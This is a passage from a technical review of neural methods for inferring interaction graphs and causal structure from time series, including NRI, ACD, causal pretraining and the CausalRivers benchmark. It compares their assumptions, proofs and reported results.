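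Later methods infer influence from the fitted model differently, but still fit a new model to each system. In *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) fit a model whose coefficients change with the current state and also show whether one series pushes another up or down. These coefficients never reach exactly zero, so Marcinkevičs and Vogt need a threshold to decide which ones count as edges. They fit a second model to the time-reversed recording, where influences should reverse direction, and choose the threshold at which the two graphs agree best after the edges of one are reversed.

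Refitting for each system is slow. Löwe and colleagues compared methods on systems of five oscillators, and tried five values of $\lambda$ for Tank and colleagues' method. That method uses one network per oscillator, so 200 test systems require 5,000 networks. Löwe and colleagues stopped at 200 because of the need to refit. Refitting also wastes information, since nothing learned from the first 199 systems about how oscillators affect each other is used for the last one.

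### Different graphs, same dynamics

ACD rests on the assumption that the systems differ in their graphs but obey the same rules. If $x_s$ is the recording of system s and $\mathcal{G}_s$ is its graph, then

$$x_s^{t+1} = g(x_s^{\le t},\, \mathcal{G}_s) + \varepsilon_s^{t+1}$$

The function g has no subscript s because every sample shares the same dynamics. Two sets of particles may have springs between different pairs, but a spring works the same way in both. Löwe and colleagues have neurons in mind, where wiring differs between recorded populations but a synapse has much the same effect in all of them. The assumption would fail if springs were stiffer in some recordings than in others and the model had no edge type for the difference.

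The equation has two unknowns, and ACD uses a network for each. The encoder $f_\phi$ infers the graph of one recording, and the decoder $f_\theta$ approximates g. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \Big[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \ell\big(x_s^{t+1},\, f_\theta(x_s^{\le t}, f_\phi(x_s))\big) + r\big(f_\phi(x_s)\big) \Big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the prediction error and r is a penalty on the graph, for instance on its number of edges. In the version that Löwe and colleagues tested, $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the next state and r is the divergence from a prior, so minimising this loss is the same as maximising NRI's evidence lower bound. They also took the architecture and training settings from NRI. The encoder's output is the graph, so nobody has to inspect any weights.

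Because g is shared, false edges also increase prediction error. A model fitted to a single recording can adjust its dynamics to fit a wrong graph, but ACD's message function has to reproduce the pull of a spring in thousands of systems. An edge between two unconnected particles therefore adds a pull that is absent from the recording.

### The edge that sends nothing

ACD's decoder works like NRI's, but one edge type must mean "no edge" and send a message of exactly zero. Kipf and colleagues had reserved such a type in only some of their experiments. Reserving this type means the edge types no longer come out in arbitrary order, so a user can tell which type means "connected" without knowing the true graph.

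The requirement also allows a short proof, in the paper's Appendix A, that a missing edge means no Granger causation inside the decoder. Suppose the graph has no edge from particle 1 to particle 3. The message from 1 to 3 is then zero whatever the two particles are doing. With $h_{ij}^t$ for the message from i to j, the prediction for particle 3 is

$$\mu_3^{t+1} = x_3^t + f_v\big(h_{23}^t + h_{43}^t + h_{53}^t,\; x_3^t\big)$$

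Each remaining message depends only on its sender and on particle 3. Particle 1's state does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing it does not change the prediction. By definition, then, particle 1 does not Granger-cause particle 3 in this model.

The proof assumes a fixed graph. In practice, the encoder uses particle 1's path when it infers all the other edges, so a different path for particle 1 could change the inferred edge from 2 to 3 and therefore the prediction for particle 3. The result also requires the "no edge" choice to be definite, because the blended samples that the decoder receives in training still let a weakened message through.

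Löwe and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the missing edges match the absence of Granger causation in the real system, provided that the data are noiseless, the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the best possible solution. The printed proof covers only the decoder, and real training isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. The claim is most convincing when there is only one edge type besides "no edge", because that type has to carry the real influence. With two or more, one of them could learn to transmit nothing useful, and the model could then draw edges of that type between non-interacting entities without losing accuracy.

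### When the edges are causes

Löwe and colleagues move from Granger causation to causation in the system itself by relying on a theorem by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, which assumes there are no hidden confounders and no influences within a single time step. ACD also assumes that the edges and the functions governing them stay the same throughout the recording, so a single decoder can serve every time step. *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time Series* (Balsells-Rodas, Sumba and colleagues, 2025) weakens this assumption: the dynamics need only stay the same while some underlying state lasts.

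Even ACD's own test data fit these conditions only approximately. ACD's particles follow the physics of Kipf and colleagues' spring simulator, which computes 100 small steps between recorded states. During those steps, a disturbance can travel from particle 1 through particle 2 to particle 3, so particle 1 has a tiny effect on particle 3's next recorded state even without a spring between them. The effect is evidently too small to matter here, but it would grow if states were recorded less often.

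Löwe and colleagues concede that nobody can verify the assumptions about edges and shared dynamics in practice, and reply that causal inference often depends on untestable assumptions. They describe their contribution as mainly empirical and leave open the conditions under which ACD, or the neural Granger methods before it, is guaranteed to find the right graph. (They also tested a version that tries to infer a hidden variable, without claiming that it can identify one.)

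### Fitting the graph to one recording

The trained decoder offers a second way to infer a graph, which Löwe and colleagues call test-time adaptation. They put the encoder aside, freeze the decoder and look for the graph under which the decoder best predicts the one recording at hand:

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{G}}\; \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{test}},\, \mathcal{G},\, f_{\theta_\star})$$

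For five particles, the search starts with random logits for each of the 20 possible edges. At every iteration, the decoder predicts the recording using the current edge probabilities, and the gradient of the loss adjusts the logits. Löwe and colleagues run 1,000 iterations per recording, whereas the encoder needs one pass. The search can also start from the encoder's prediction.

On both the particles and the oscillators, test-time adaptation gave better graphs than the encoder when training data were scarce, and worse graphs when data were plentiful. One reason it did better with little data is that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. With 100 training recordings of particles, the encoder's graphs were much better on the training data than on new data, while the decoder's predictions worsened less, so the frozen decoder was the more reliable of the two networks.

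The other reason has to do with amortisation itself. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the error of an encoder into two parts. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the correct probabilities of each graph given the recording, under the trained decoder, and let $q^\star$ be the closest distribution to it that the model's format allows. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}[q_\phi \,\|\, p] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q^\star \,\|\, p]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q_\phi \,\|\, p] - \mathrm{KL}[q^\star \,\|\, p]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

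The approximation gap comes from the form of the approximate posterior, for example from treating edges as independent. The amortisation gap arises because one encoder serves every recording and is not perfect for any of them. Optimising the logits for a single recording can close the amortisation gap but not the approximation gap. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured both gaps in models of images. They were about equal for handwritten digits, but the amortisation gap was much larger for colour photographs. Those proportions may not hold for graphs, but they show that the amortisation gap can be large.

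Test-time adaptation minimises the loss directly, so it is less obvious why the encoder sometimes does better. The search may settle on a poor solution. A slightly inaccurate decoder may also predict a short recording best with a slightly wrong graph, in which case a better search would not help. An encoder trained on 50,000 systems has at least learned what the paths of connected particles usually look like. As the encoder got better, starting the search from the encoder's prediction improved the results on the particles, but not on the oscillators.

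Even with plenty of data, an encoder isn't always more accurate than a search. In *Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (2023, first presented in 2019), Alet, Weng and colleagues search for the graph during training as well as testing. They keep a small library of message networks and try different assignments of networks to edges. They keep changes that improve the prediction, and occasionally one that worsens it so that the search doesn't get stuck on a poor graph. An encoder with NRI's design proposes the changes and is trained on the graphs that the search has found so far. On charged particles with the full training set, this method got 88.4% of edges right, compared with 82.1% for NRI. It needed between a fifth and a third as much data to reach the same accuracy.

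Alet and colleagues attribute the improvement on charged particles to choosing the edges jointly. If there is a 40% chance that A drives B and a 60% chance that B drives A, but they can't both be true, an encoder that treats the edges as independent still assigns a 24% probability to both. Löwe and colleagues did not test charged particles, so their finding that the encoder performs better when data is plentiful may be specific to springs and oscillators.

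### Results on complete, clean recordings

In their own simulations, Löwe and colleagues let connections run one way, so particle 1 can pull particle 2 without being pulled back, unlike with a real spring. They say this makes the graph describe causes instead of correlations, although a two-way spring is also causal, in both directions. One-way connections do make it possible to test whether a method infers directions correctly. If each direction independently has an even chance of an edge, a method that correctly inferred the number of edges between each pair, but nothing about their direction, would still have an AUROC of 0.875.

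On one-way springs, ACD's AUROC was 0.999. ACD was not compared with other methods here because most of them had no obvious way to handle two-dimensional motion. The table gives AUROC for the other two datasets. Netsim contains simulated brain scans of 50 subjects, with 15 regions.

| Method | Kuramoto oscillators | Netsim |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive loss when noise is added to an input (MPIR) | 0.502 | 0.484 |
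| Transfer entropy | 0.560 | 0.543 |
| Neural Granger causality | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| The same idea with a leaner recurrent network (eSRU) | 0.607 | 0.670 |
| Mutual information | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Linear Granger causality | 0.647 | 0.503 |
| ACD | 0.952 | 0.688 |

The lead on the oscillators is very large, and some of it comes from the set-up. ACD trained on up to 50,000 other systems, while each rival had a single recording of at most 99 steps, far fewer than the 500 or 1,000 with which Tank and colleagues did well. That is the advantage ACD is meant to have, and it doesn't take many systems to get it: with test-time adaptation, fewer than 50 training recordings were enough to beat every rival. The inputs are harder to excuse. ACD also received each oscillator's velocity, which contains the combined influence of the others. Löwe and colleagues argue that this is fair because recurrent methods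 can work out velocities from several time steps and ACD's decoder can't. Giving the rivals the same numbers would have settled the matter. (All the scores exclude each series' influence on itself, which is the easiest to detect, so the rivals look worse here than in their own papers.)

ACD's main advantage doesn't apply to Netsim, because all 50 subjects have the same graph. Löwe and colleagues replaced the encoder with one set of edge probabilities for the whole dataset, which they learned through the decoder, and then applied test-time adaptation. They did all of this on the same 50 recordings they used for scoring, and the other methods were also fitted to the recordings they were scored on. ACD's 95% confidence interval, about 0.64 to 0.74, includes the scores of both mutual information and eSRU. There is therefore no sign that ACD beats a simple measure of dependence such as mutual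 information when there is only one graph to find.

### Measurement noise

Real instruments are imprecise, so Löwe and colleagues added random errors to the recordings of particles and oscillators. These errors change only the recordings, whereas the term $\varepsilon$ in ACD's equation affects all later motion. The errors' standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for the clean data. At each noise level, they trained five models and tested them on equally noisy data.

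Accuracy fell steadily as the errors grew, a decline Löwe and colleagues call graceful. But at the highest level, where errors were a third the size of the signal's own variation, ACD lost nearly all of its lead and did only about as well as the rival methods had done on clean oscillator data, where the best of them reached 0.647. Löwe and colleagues report no scores for the rivals on noisy data, so ACD may still be the best of these methods there.

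## What happens when relations change, differ in kind or depend on one another?

NRI and ACD give each pair of entities one relation from a short list for the whole recording. They also assign each pair's probabilities independently of every other pair's. Real systems can break all these assumptions. Two particles may repel each other while a spring pulls them together, and a basketball defender may follow one opponent for five seconds and then switch to another.

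### Several forces at once

Suppose a pair of particles can have a spring between them, an electric force, both or neither. NRI needs one edge type per combination, so four here and $2^n$ for n forces, and each type's message network trains only on pairs with exactly that combination. The "spring and electric force" network therefore has to learn how a spring pulls, even though the "spring only" network learns it too. The feedback is also crude, because NRI cannot represent that "spring only" is half right for a pair with both forces.

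Factorised NRI, which Webb and colleagues introduced, uses a stack of graphs with one layer per force. It cuts the encoder's output for each pair into segments and applies a separate softmax to each:

$$q(z_{ij}^a \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(h_{(i,j)}^{2,a}\big)$$

Here *a* is the layer. The decoder receives the edges from all layers and adds up their messages, so a pair with both forces gets a spring message plus a charge message. With two edge types per layer, ten forces need 20 message networks instead of 1,024.

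On five particles with springs and charges, factorised NRI got both relations right for 94.0% of pairs, compared with 89.1% for NRI and 25% for guessing. Both models have four message networks in this case, so a smaller number of networks can't explain the gain, which was almost entirely on the charges. With a third force, factorised NRI scored 63.3% and NRI 57.9%, but each score has a standard error of more than six points, so the difference may be due to chance. Factorised NRI also doesn't label the layers it infers. Wang and Pang, in *Iterative Structural Inference of Directed Graphs*, point out that matching layers to forces requires the true graph, which a user with a new system doesn't have.

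### Relations that change over time

*Generating Hypotheses of Dynamic Causal Graphs in Neuroscience* (2025) notes that the brain's causal graph varies with its state and task, while existing methods tend to assume either linear dynamics or a fixed graph. Graber and Schwing (2020), in *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference*, drop the fixed graph and infer a new one at every time step. Their prior, in the notation of Kofinas and colleagues, is a learned network instead of a constant:

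$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p\big(z^t \mid x^{1:t},\, z^{1:t-1}\big)$$

The prior predicts each graph from the states so far and the earlier graphs. The encoder also receives later states, so in training it can use where a defender ran next to infer whom he was following. Those later states aren't available during forecasting, so the graph has to come from the prior. The divergence term in the training objective prepares the prior for this by penalising differences between its distribution over graphs and the encoder's.

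Inferring a graph at every step gives the model far more room to store the trajectory in the graphs. With five particles, two edge types and 49 steps, the graphs can hold 980 bits, compared with 20 for a single graph. Webb and colleagues' remedy, splitting each recording in half, doesn't carry over because the relations may differ between the halves. The learned prior offers some protection because it penalises edges that can't be predicted from the past.

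Graber and Schwing found that letting relations change over time improved forecasts on several real-world datasets. Better forecasts can't confirm that the inferred edges are correct, and nobody has a true moment-by-moment graph of who influences whom in a basketball game to check them against. *Memory Augmented Dynamic Neural Relational Inference* (2021) adds that their method keeps its whole history in one recurrent state, which easily loses older information, and proposes a separate memory.

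### Indirect influence

If gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 activates gene 3, gene 1's activity will help predict gene 3's, and a method may draw an edge between genes 1 and 3. Wang and Pang's method, iSIDG, tries to remove such edges by changing the graph the encoder uses. It starts with every pair joined, as NRI does. After some training, it averages the inferred edges over all the recordings, mixes the result with the fully connected graph, and drops the pairs that fall below a threshold. The encoder then passes messages only along the remaining edges, and the cycle repeats.

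The training loss also gains three penalties. One favours sparse graphs, another discourages unconnected nodes, and the third is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ holds the recorded states of entity i. An edge costs little if the two entities have similar states. In the chain of genes, gene 3 responds later than gene 2, so its activity tends to differ more from gene 1's and the indirect edge costs more.

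Wang and Pang report an AUROC of 0.862 for their method on a simulated chain of this kind, compared with 0.705 for NRI and 0.650 for ACD. When they removed the penalty $\Omega$, indirect edges reappeared. On springs, their method scored 0.905 and NRI scored 0.892, with overlapping intervals.

The penalty helps only where direct neighbours behave alike. If gene 1 represses gene 2, one is high when the other is low, and $\Omega$ penalises a real edge. $\Omega$ is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which gene drives which. Averaging the inferred edges requires every recording to come from the same graph, so the method loses ACD's main attraction. On a real network of 96 genes, the AUROC was 0.567. Wang and Pang call those results unreliable and recommend the method for systems with tens of entities.

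### Graded and partly shared relations

A list of edge types puts each pair of agents in exactly one category. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Inspired Neural Networks for Relational Inference*, argue that real categories mix and interact. Their model describes individual agents instead of pairs. A network maps each agent's observed behaviour to graded preferences over a set of hidden categories. A nonlinear model of opinion dynamics then combines these preferences with the distances between agents to predict how the agents will move. Mutually exclusive categories can still emerge without the modeller imposing them.

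Yang and colleagues test whether the model's categories are interpretable and how well it makes long-range predictions. The model infers each pedestrian's inclination, whereas NRI infers which entities influence which. Because distance largely determines who affects whom in Yang and colleagues' model, someone who wants to know whether two distant entities influence each other would still need an explicit graph.

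Graphs can also resemble one another across systems, which ACD ignores. It shares the dynamics between recordings but has no common graph from which the individual ones vary. The brains of 22 people doing similar things probably have much of their connectivity in common. Lin, Lei and Michailidis (2024), in *A VAE-based Framework for Learning Multi-Level Neural Granger-Causal Connectivity*, add a group-level graph above the individual ones, and the edges can be either binary or continuous. When the strengths are continuous, the estimate for one person can combine two normal distributions, weighting each by its precision:

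$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\mu_q/\sigma_q^2 + \mu_p/\sigma_p^2}{1/\sigma_q^2 + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

If one person's recording gives a strength of 0.8 with variance 0.04, and the group gives 0.2 with variance 0.01, the combined estimate is 0.32. When a recording is short or noisy, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the group, which makes it more stable but can hide a real difference in that person. Lin and colleagues applied the framework to scalp recordings of electrical brain activity from 22 subjects, but there is no true graph to compare the results with.

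### Edges that depend on one another

The assumption that edges are independent is harder to drop, because the encoder's whole output format depends on it. Suppose that series A and B rise and fall almost together, and that C follows a moment later. If C moves more than it would with neither driving it but less than it would with both, the data show that exactly one of them drives C, but not which one.

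The table gives the correct probabilities in such a case, with 1% for each unlikely graph, and two attempts to match those probabilities with independent edges.

| | Correct | Independent, 50% each | Independent, best for the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A drives C | 49% | 25% | 95.3% |
| Only B drives C | 49% | 25% | 0.06% |
| Both | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Neither | 1% | 25% | 2.3% |
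| $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\Vert\, p]$, in nats | 0 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Each edge has a 50% chance of being real, but treating the edges as independent at 50% each puts half of the total probability on graphs that the data nearly rule out. The evidence lower bound falls short of $\log p(x)$ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\Vert\, p]$, which is large when $q$ gives such graphs this much probability. The best approximation with independent edges therefore gives A's edge a probability of 97.6% and B's 2.4%. Swapping A and B would score equally well, so the choice is arbitrary, but the resulting graph doesn't show that they were tied. Statisticians call the restriction to independent parts a mean-field approximation.

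In a 2022 workshop paper, Bennett and Yu, in *Rethinking Neural Relational Inference for Granger Causal Discovery*, argue that this approximation harms NRI even on simple linear systems. Bennett (2023), in *On Machine Learning Methods for Time Series with Financial Applications*, gives an extended version. The test systems follow

$$x_j^{t+1} = c\Big(x_j^t + \sum_{i \neq j} A_{ij}\, x_i^t\Big) + \varepsilon_j^{t+1}$$

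where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if i drives j and 0 otherwise, and the noise has variance 1. If the other edges are known, the log-odds that i drives j are

$$c\sum_t x_i^t\Big(x_j^{t+1} - c\,x_j^t - c\sum_{k \neq i,j} A_{kj}\,x_k^t\Big) - \frac{c^2}{2}\sum_t (x_i^t)^2 + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with p the prior probability of an edge. (These constants come from expanding the square in the normal density, and the thesis prints slightly different ones.) The bracket holds what is left of j's next value after subtracting the contributions of j itself and its other drivers. If i and k move together and k already accounts for j, little remains for i to explain, so evidence for one edge counts against the other.

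Bennett turns this into a "difficulty indicator" for each absent edge, which compares the part of the formula that involves other edges with the part that doesn't. The indicator is non-zero on average when j has another driver that shares a common ancestor with i. Bennett then runs NRI on three-series systems, with 1,000 training recordings of 200 steps each and a decoder with the correct linear form.

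| Graph | Absent edges flagged as difficult | NRI's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 | 3 | 0.51 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 |
| C: 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 3 | 0.66 |

On graph A, NRI classified almost every absent edge as present. Across all 16 directed graphs on three nodes, the mean AUROC was 0.99 where the indicator flagged no edges and 0.58 where it flagged three. NRI fails here on a problem that ordinary regression solves.

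It is much less clear that independence is the reason. When Bennett replaced the encoder with one free set of probabilities per edge, the model still treated edges as independent, yet it recovered all three graphs perfectly. Bennett attributes this to pooling 1,000 recordings of the same graph, which leaves no uncertainty for the edges to share, whereas NRI infers the edges from each recording separately.

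But a single recording leaves almost no uncertainty about the graph either. For graphs A and C, c is 0.45. Over 200 steps, the true graph then has a higher log-likelihood than any alternative by at least $c^2T/2$ on average, which is about 20 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. When nearly all the probability belongs to one graph, independent edges can represent it almost exactly. The errors don't fit the tie between A and B either, since a mean-field method should return one of two rival edges, and NRI returned both. A likelier explanation is that the encoder never learned to turn these recordings into graphs, and that correlated series make this harder to learn.

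Bennett's attempted fix supports the same conclusion. It draws the edges from a correlated distribution, using a second network to output the correlations. This did not improve results on the three-series graphs, where the AUROC was 0.51 on A and 0.50 on C. On four harder graphs with twelve series, however, it raised the AUROC from 0.52–0.55 to 0.63–0.72. Twelve series have 132 possible edges and so 8,646 correlations between edges, and the computation needed grows with the fourth power of the number of series. Bennett suggests that the correlations may have been too weak for the encoder to detect, and that the encoder's output varied too much between recordings.

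### Inferring incoming edges together

In the log-odds above, the only other edges that matter are those into the same target. With independent priors and every state on record, the exact posterior therefore splits into one joint distribution per target. *Collective Relational Inference for learning heterogeneous interactions* (2023) uses this structure. If $z_{(j)}$ is a full assignment of types to the edges into j, then

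$$p(z_{(j)} \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z_{(j)}) \prod_t \mathcal{N}\big(\Delta x_j^t;\; f(z_{(j)}, x^t),\; \sigma^2\big)$$

where $\Delta x_j^t$ is the observed change in j's state and f is the change that the message networks predict. For series C, the method tries all four combinations of edges from A and B and weights each by how well it predicts C. If "only A" and "only B" predict equally well, both keep about half the probability. Training alternates between updating these weights and improving the message networks.

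The method did much better than NRI on Bennett and Yu's graphs A and C, even though the comparison used the best of five NRI runs. After training on systems of five particles connected by springs, it labelled more than 99% of edges correctly in systems of ten particles, while the best competing method labelled about 70% correctly.

These gains are large, but the method differs from NRI in two ways. It models the incoming edges jointly, and it replaces the encoder with a direct comparison of candidate graphs by their predictions. The second change probably matters more on the linear systems, where one recording nearly determines the graph. A fair test of joint modelling would keep the direct comparison and force the edges to be independent.

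Trying every combination also takes a lot of computation. With two edge types, each particle has 16 combinations in a system of five and 512 in a system of ten. In a system of fifty, each would have about $6 \times 10^{14}$, so the exact method needs a short list of possible neighbours. A variant handles particles whose neighbours change over time by updating its estimate for a pair whenever the two come within range.

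Grouping by target also misses dependence between targets. In Kipf and colleagues' simulations, charged particles attract if their signs differ and repel if they match, so the relations of particle 1 with particles 2 and 3 determine the relation between 2 and 3. There are 1,024 ways to label the ten pairs among five particles, but only 16 are physically possible. Alet and colleagues' search scores whole graphs, so it can in principle use this dependence, but it is slow.

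### A formula as well as a graph

All these methods can return a graph while the form of the interaction stays hidden in a neural network. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the message and update networks with sums of simple terms. The message from one entity to another might be 0.5 times the sine of the difference between their states plus 0.1 times their product. A penalty on the coefficients keeps most of them small. Liang and colleagues argue that this should also improve the graph, because a short formula is less able than a flexible network to compensate for a false edge.

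Their method, COSINE, uses a language model to write a library of candidate terms. For each library, COSINE fits the edge probabilities and the terms' coefficients together by gradient descent. The language model then receives the prediction loss and the coefficients, and proposes terms to delete or add. COSINE keeps the new library only if it lowers the loss on validation data, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. Like Sun and colleagues' method, COSINE fits one graph at a time and has to start again for a new system.

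On 50 coupled oscillators in a network with a few highly connected hubs, COSINE reached an AUROC of 0.9985, compared with 0.697 for NRI. Both had only 30 recordings of 30 steps, whereas Kipf and colleagues trained NRI on tens of thousands of simulations. Liang and colleagues list the recovered terms for a different kind of network, in which each pair of oscillators is linked with the same probability. The largest message term there was the sine of the phase difference, which is the true interaction.

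A nearly perfect graph doesn't guarantee the right formula. In a simulated biochemical network, the true message depends only on the sender's level x, through $x/(1+x)$. COSINE recovered the graph with an AUROC of 0.996, but the true term was not among its three largest message terms, which were the squared difference between the sender's and receiver's levels, the absolute difference and the product. A formula can also get full marks while containing spurious terms, because Liang and colleagues count a true term as found if it is among the three largest. In their diffusion system, the true term had a coefficient of 0.17, and two spurious ones had 0.12 and 0.11.

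The graph also depends on the library. When Liang and colleagues used language models with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC on the biochemical network fell to about 0.53, close to chance. With models of 14 billion parameters or more, it was at least 0.88. The test equations are all well known and probably appeared in the language models' training data, so an unfamiliar mechanism could be a harder test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nearly equivalent terms may be impossible to tell apart when data are limited and noisy.

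## Can a network trained on simulated graphs read the graph of a new system?

NRI's encoder recovered the relations among charged particles much better when Kipf and colleagues trained it on the true graphs. Nobody has thousands of true graphs for brains or rivers, but a simulator can produce as many as needed. This suggests a second kind of amortisation, in which researchers simulate many systems with known graphs, train a network to output the graph from the data, and then apply the network to a real recording.

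The term "amortized causal discovery" refers to two kinds of training. Löwe and colleagues' ACD learns only by predicting motion, without receiving a true graph, and can train on recordings of the systems under study. *DAG-FM* (2026) uses the term to mean training on simulated graphs. A network trained this way doesn't need a decoder, but everything it learns about causes comes from the simulator.

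### Learning from simulated answers

The simulator draws a random graph G and random rules for how the connected variables affect one another, then runs the system to produce data D. The network receives D and outputs a probability for each possible edge. Training adjusts the network to bring these probabilities closer to G, then repeats the process with a new simulated system.

Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, show what this procedure is aiming at. The ideal output is the posterior $p(G \mid D)$, the probability of each graph given the data. Nobody can compute it, but the distance to it can be rewritten:

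$$\mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(G \mid D)\,\|\,q_\phi(G \mid D)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(G)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(D \mid G)}\big[\log q_\phi(G \mid D)\big] + \text{const}$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only pairs of graphs and data, which the simulator supplies. If 70% of the simulated systems that produce a certain kind of data have an edge from entity 1 to entity 2, the network minimises its loss by giving that edge a probability of 70%.

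NRI minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$, which matters when the data support two graphs equally well. In the earlier example, where exactly one of A and B drives C, NRI's objective arbitrarily favours one edge. The supervised objective gives each edge 50%, which is correct for each edge on its own.

### AVICI and CSIvA

Lorch and colleagues' method, AVICI, takes a table with one row per observation and one column per variable. Its eight layers use attention, an operation that updates each entry with a weighted mix of other entries. Every layer first mixes information across the variables within an observation, then across the observations of a variable. The network then keeps the largest value of each feature over all observations, which leaves one vector per variable. From this vector it computes two more, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the probability of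 an edge from i to j is

$$q(i \to j) = \sigma(\tau\, u_i \cdot v_j + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\tau$ and b are learned constants. Because $u$ and $v$ differ, the edge from i to j can have a different probability from the edge from j to i. Shuffling the rows changes nothing, and shuffling the columns only shuffles the graph in the same way. The design also accepts tables of any size, so a network trained on 2 to 50 variables can run on 100.

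Lorch and colleagues trained separate AVICI networks for linear systems, nonlinear systems and simulated gene regulation, then tested them on graphs, functions and noise from outside the training range. On nonlinear systems with 30 variables and some interventions in the data, the AUPRC fell from 0.97 on familiar kinds of system to 0.65 on unfamiliar ones, which still beat the older methods in the comparison. On the gene data without interventions, AVICI's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was zero because no true edge passed the 50% threshold, although its ranking of edges was better than chance. When half the data came from simulated gene knockouts, F1 rose to 0.34, compared with 0.09 for the best rival method.

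*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) presented CSIvA, which was developed at about the same time. CSIvA alternates attention in a similar way but outputs the edges one by one, so each probability depends on the edges already chosen. In the example with A and B, CSIvA could give A's edge 50% and then, having included it, give B's only 2%. This removes the independence assumption but requires a long sequence of decisions. Ke and colleagues found the sequence too hard to learn by itself, so they also trained the network to predict each variable's causes and effects directly.

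### From tables to time series

AVICI and CSIvA treat the rows as unordered. Stein, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2024), in *Embracing the black box*, applied the same idea to time series and called it causal pretraining. Their networks output one probability for each combination of sender, receiver and delay, so five series with up to three steps of delay require 75 probabilities. To make a training example, they choose some of these connections at random, give each a random strength and a function such as a sine or a square, and run the system with added noise. They discard systems whose values grow without bound.

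Most possible edges are absent, so a network can get a fairly low loss by predicting "no edges" every time. Stein and colleagues discourage this by adding an output that predicts the number of edges and penalising its squared error. They also feed the correlations between delayed series into the network, and penalise confident predictions of edges between series that are barely correlated.

Training on 5,000 systems of one narrow kind worked badly. On linear systems with five series, the best network had an AUROC of 0.63, while a linear Granger test scored 1.00. Training on a mixture of six kinds raised the best AUROC to 0.977, slightly above the 0.958 for plain delayed correlation on the same test. Stein and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mixture's breadth, though it also contained twelve times as many systems.

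They also compared causal pretraining with ACD on five Kuramoto oscillators, training five network designs on 50,000 simulations with known graphs. The best design had an AUROC of 0.954, about the same as ACD's 0.952, and the other four scored between 0.825 and 0.905. Training with the true graphs therefore gave no clear advantage here, although ACD's inputs included each oscillator's velocity, while these networks received a single number per oscillator.

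In *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026) use a much broader training set. They train transformers (networks built from attention layers) with up to 24 million parameters on 275,000 examples, and the models handle up to 12 series. About a sixth of the examples are "causal twins", new series with a known graph, generated by a causal model that was fitted to a real recording from a field such as energy or weather. In a smaller experiment, replacing a fifth of the synthetic examples with twins raised the AUROC on simulated brain scans from 0.87 to 0.96.

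The largest model was trained without oscillator data, yet it had an AUROC of 0.973 on five oscillators. An earlier causal-pretraining network, also trained without oscillator data, scored 0.541. These scores count each delay as a separate edge, so they aren't directly comparable with ACD's. The largest model's result is good evidence that training on a broad dataset can carry over to a physical system the dataset doesn't contain. The scores of 0.97 to 0.999 on "realistic" data are weaker evidence because those test sets are also causal twins, so the graph to be found belongs to a fitted model, and the same technique produced part of the training data.

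Kougioulis and colleagues also add a training term that pulls each edge probability towards the observed delayed correlation, most strongly where the correlation is high. The term raised AUROC slightly on synthetic data, from 0.914 to 0.926. But a hidden confounder can make two series strongly correlated without any edge between them, and the term would then raise the probability of a false edge. Their simulated systems contain no hidden confounders, so their tests couldn't detect this problem.

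Recordings without graphs are plentiful, so one possible shortcut is to extract the graph from a network trained only to forecast. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tested this with Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, on three linear datasets. The model forecast well, but the graphs extracted from it were noisy. Further training on data from the same domain improved both the forecasts and the graphs.

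### Testing on rivers

Rivers are one of the few real systems with a large known graph, because water that passes an upstream station reaches the next station later. Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025), in *CausalRivers*, collected flow measurements taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They worked out which station feeds which from official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every edge by hand. *CausalRivers* tests methods on thousands of small groups of stations taken from the full graph.

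The data violate several standard assumptions. Rain falls on many stations at once and acts as a hidden confounder. Water also flows faster when the river is high, so the delay between two stations keeps changing.

The table gives AUROC for eastern Germany. The simplest rule ignores time and points every arrow from the station with less water to the one with more.

| Stations in each group | Smaller to larger river | Linear Granger causality | Causal pretraining (transformer) | PTCD |
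|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, connected | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 5, connected | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5, in a single chain | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 2 connected, 1 unrelated | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3, with their shared source removed | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

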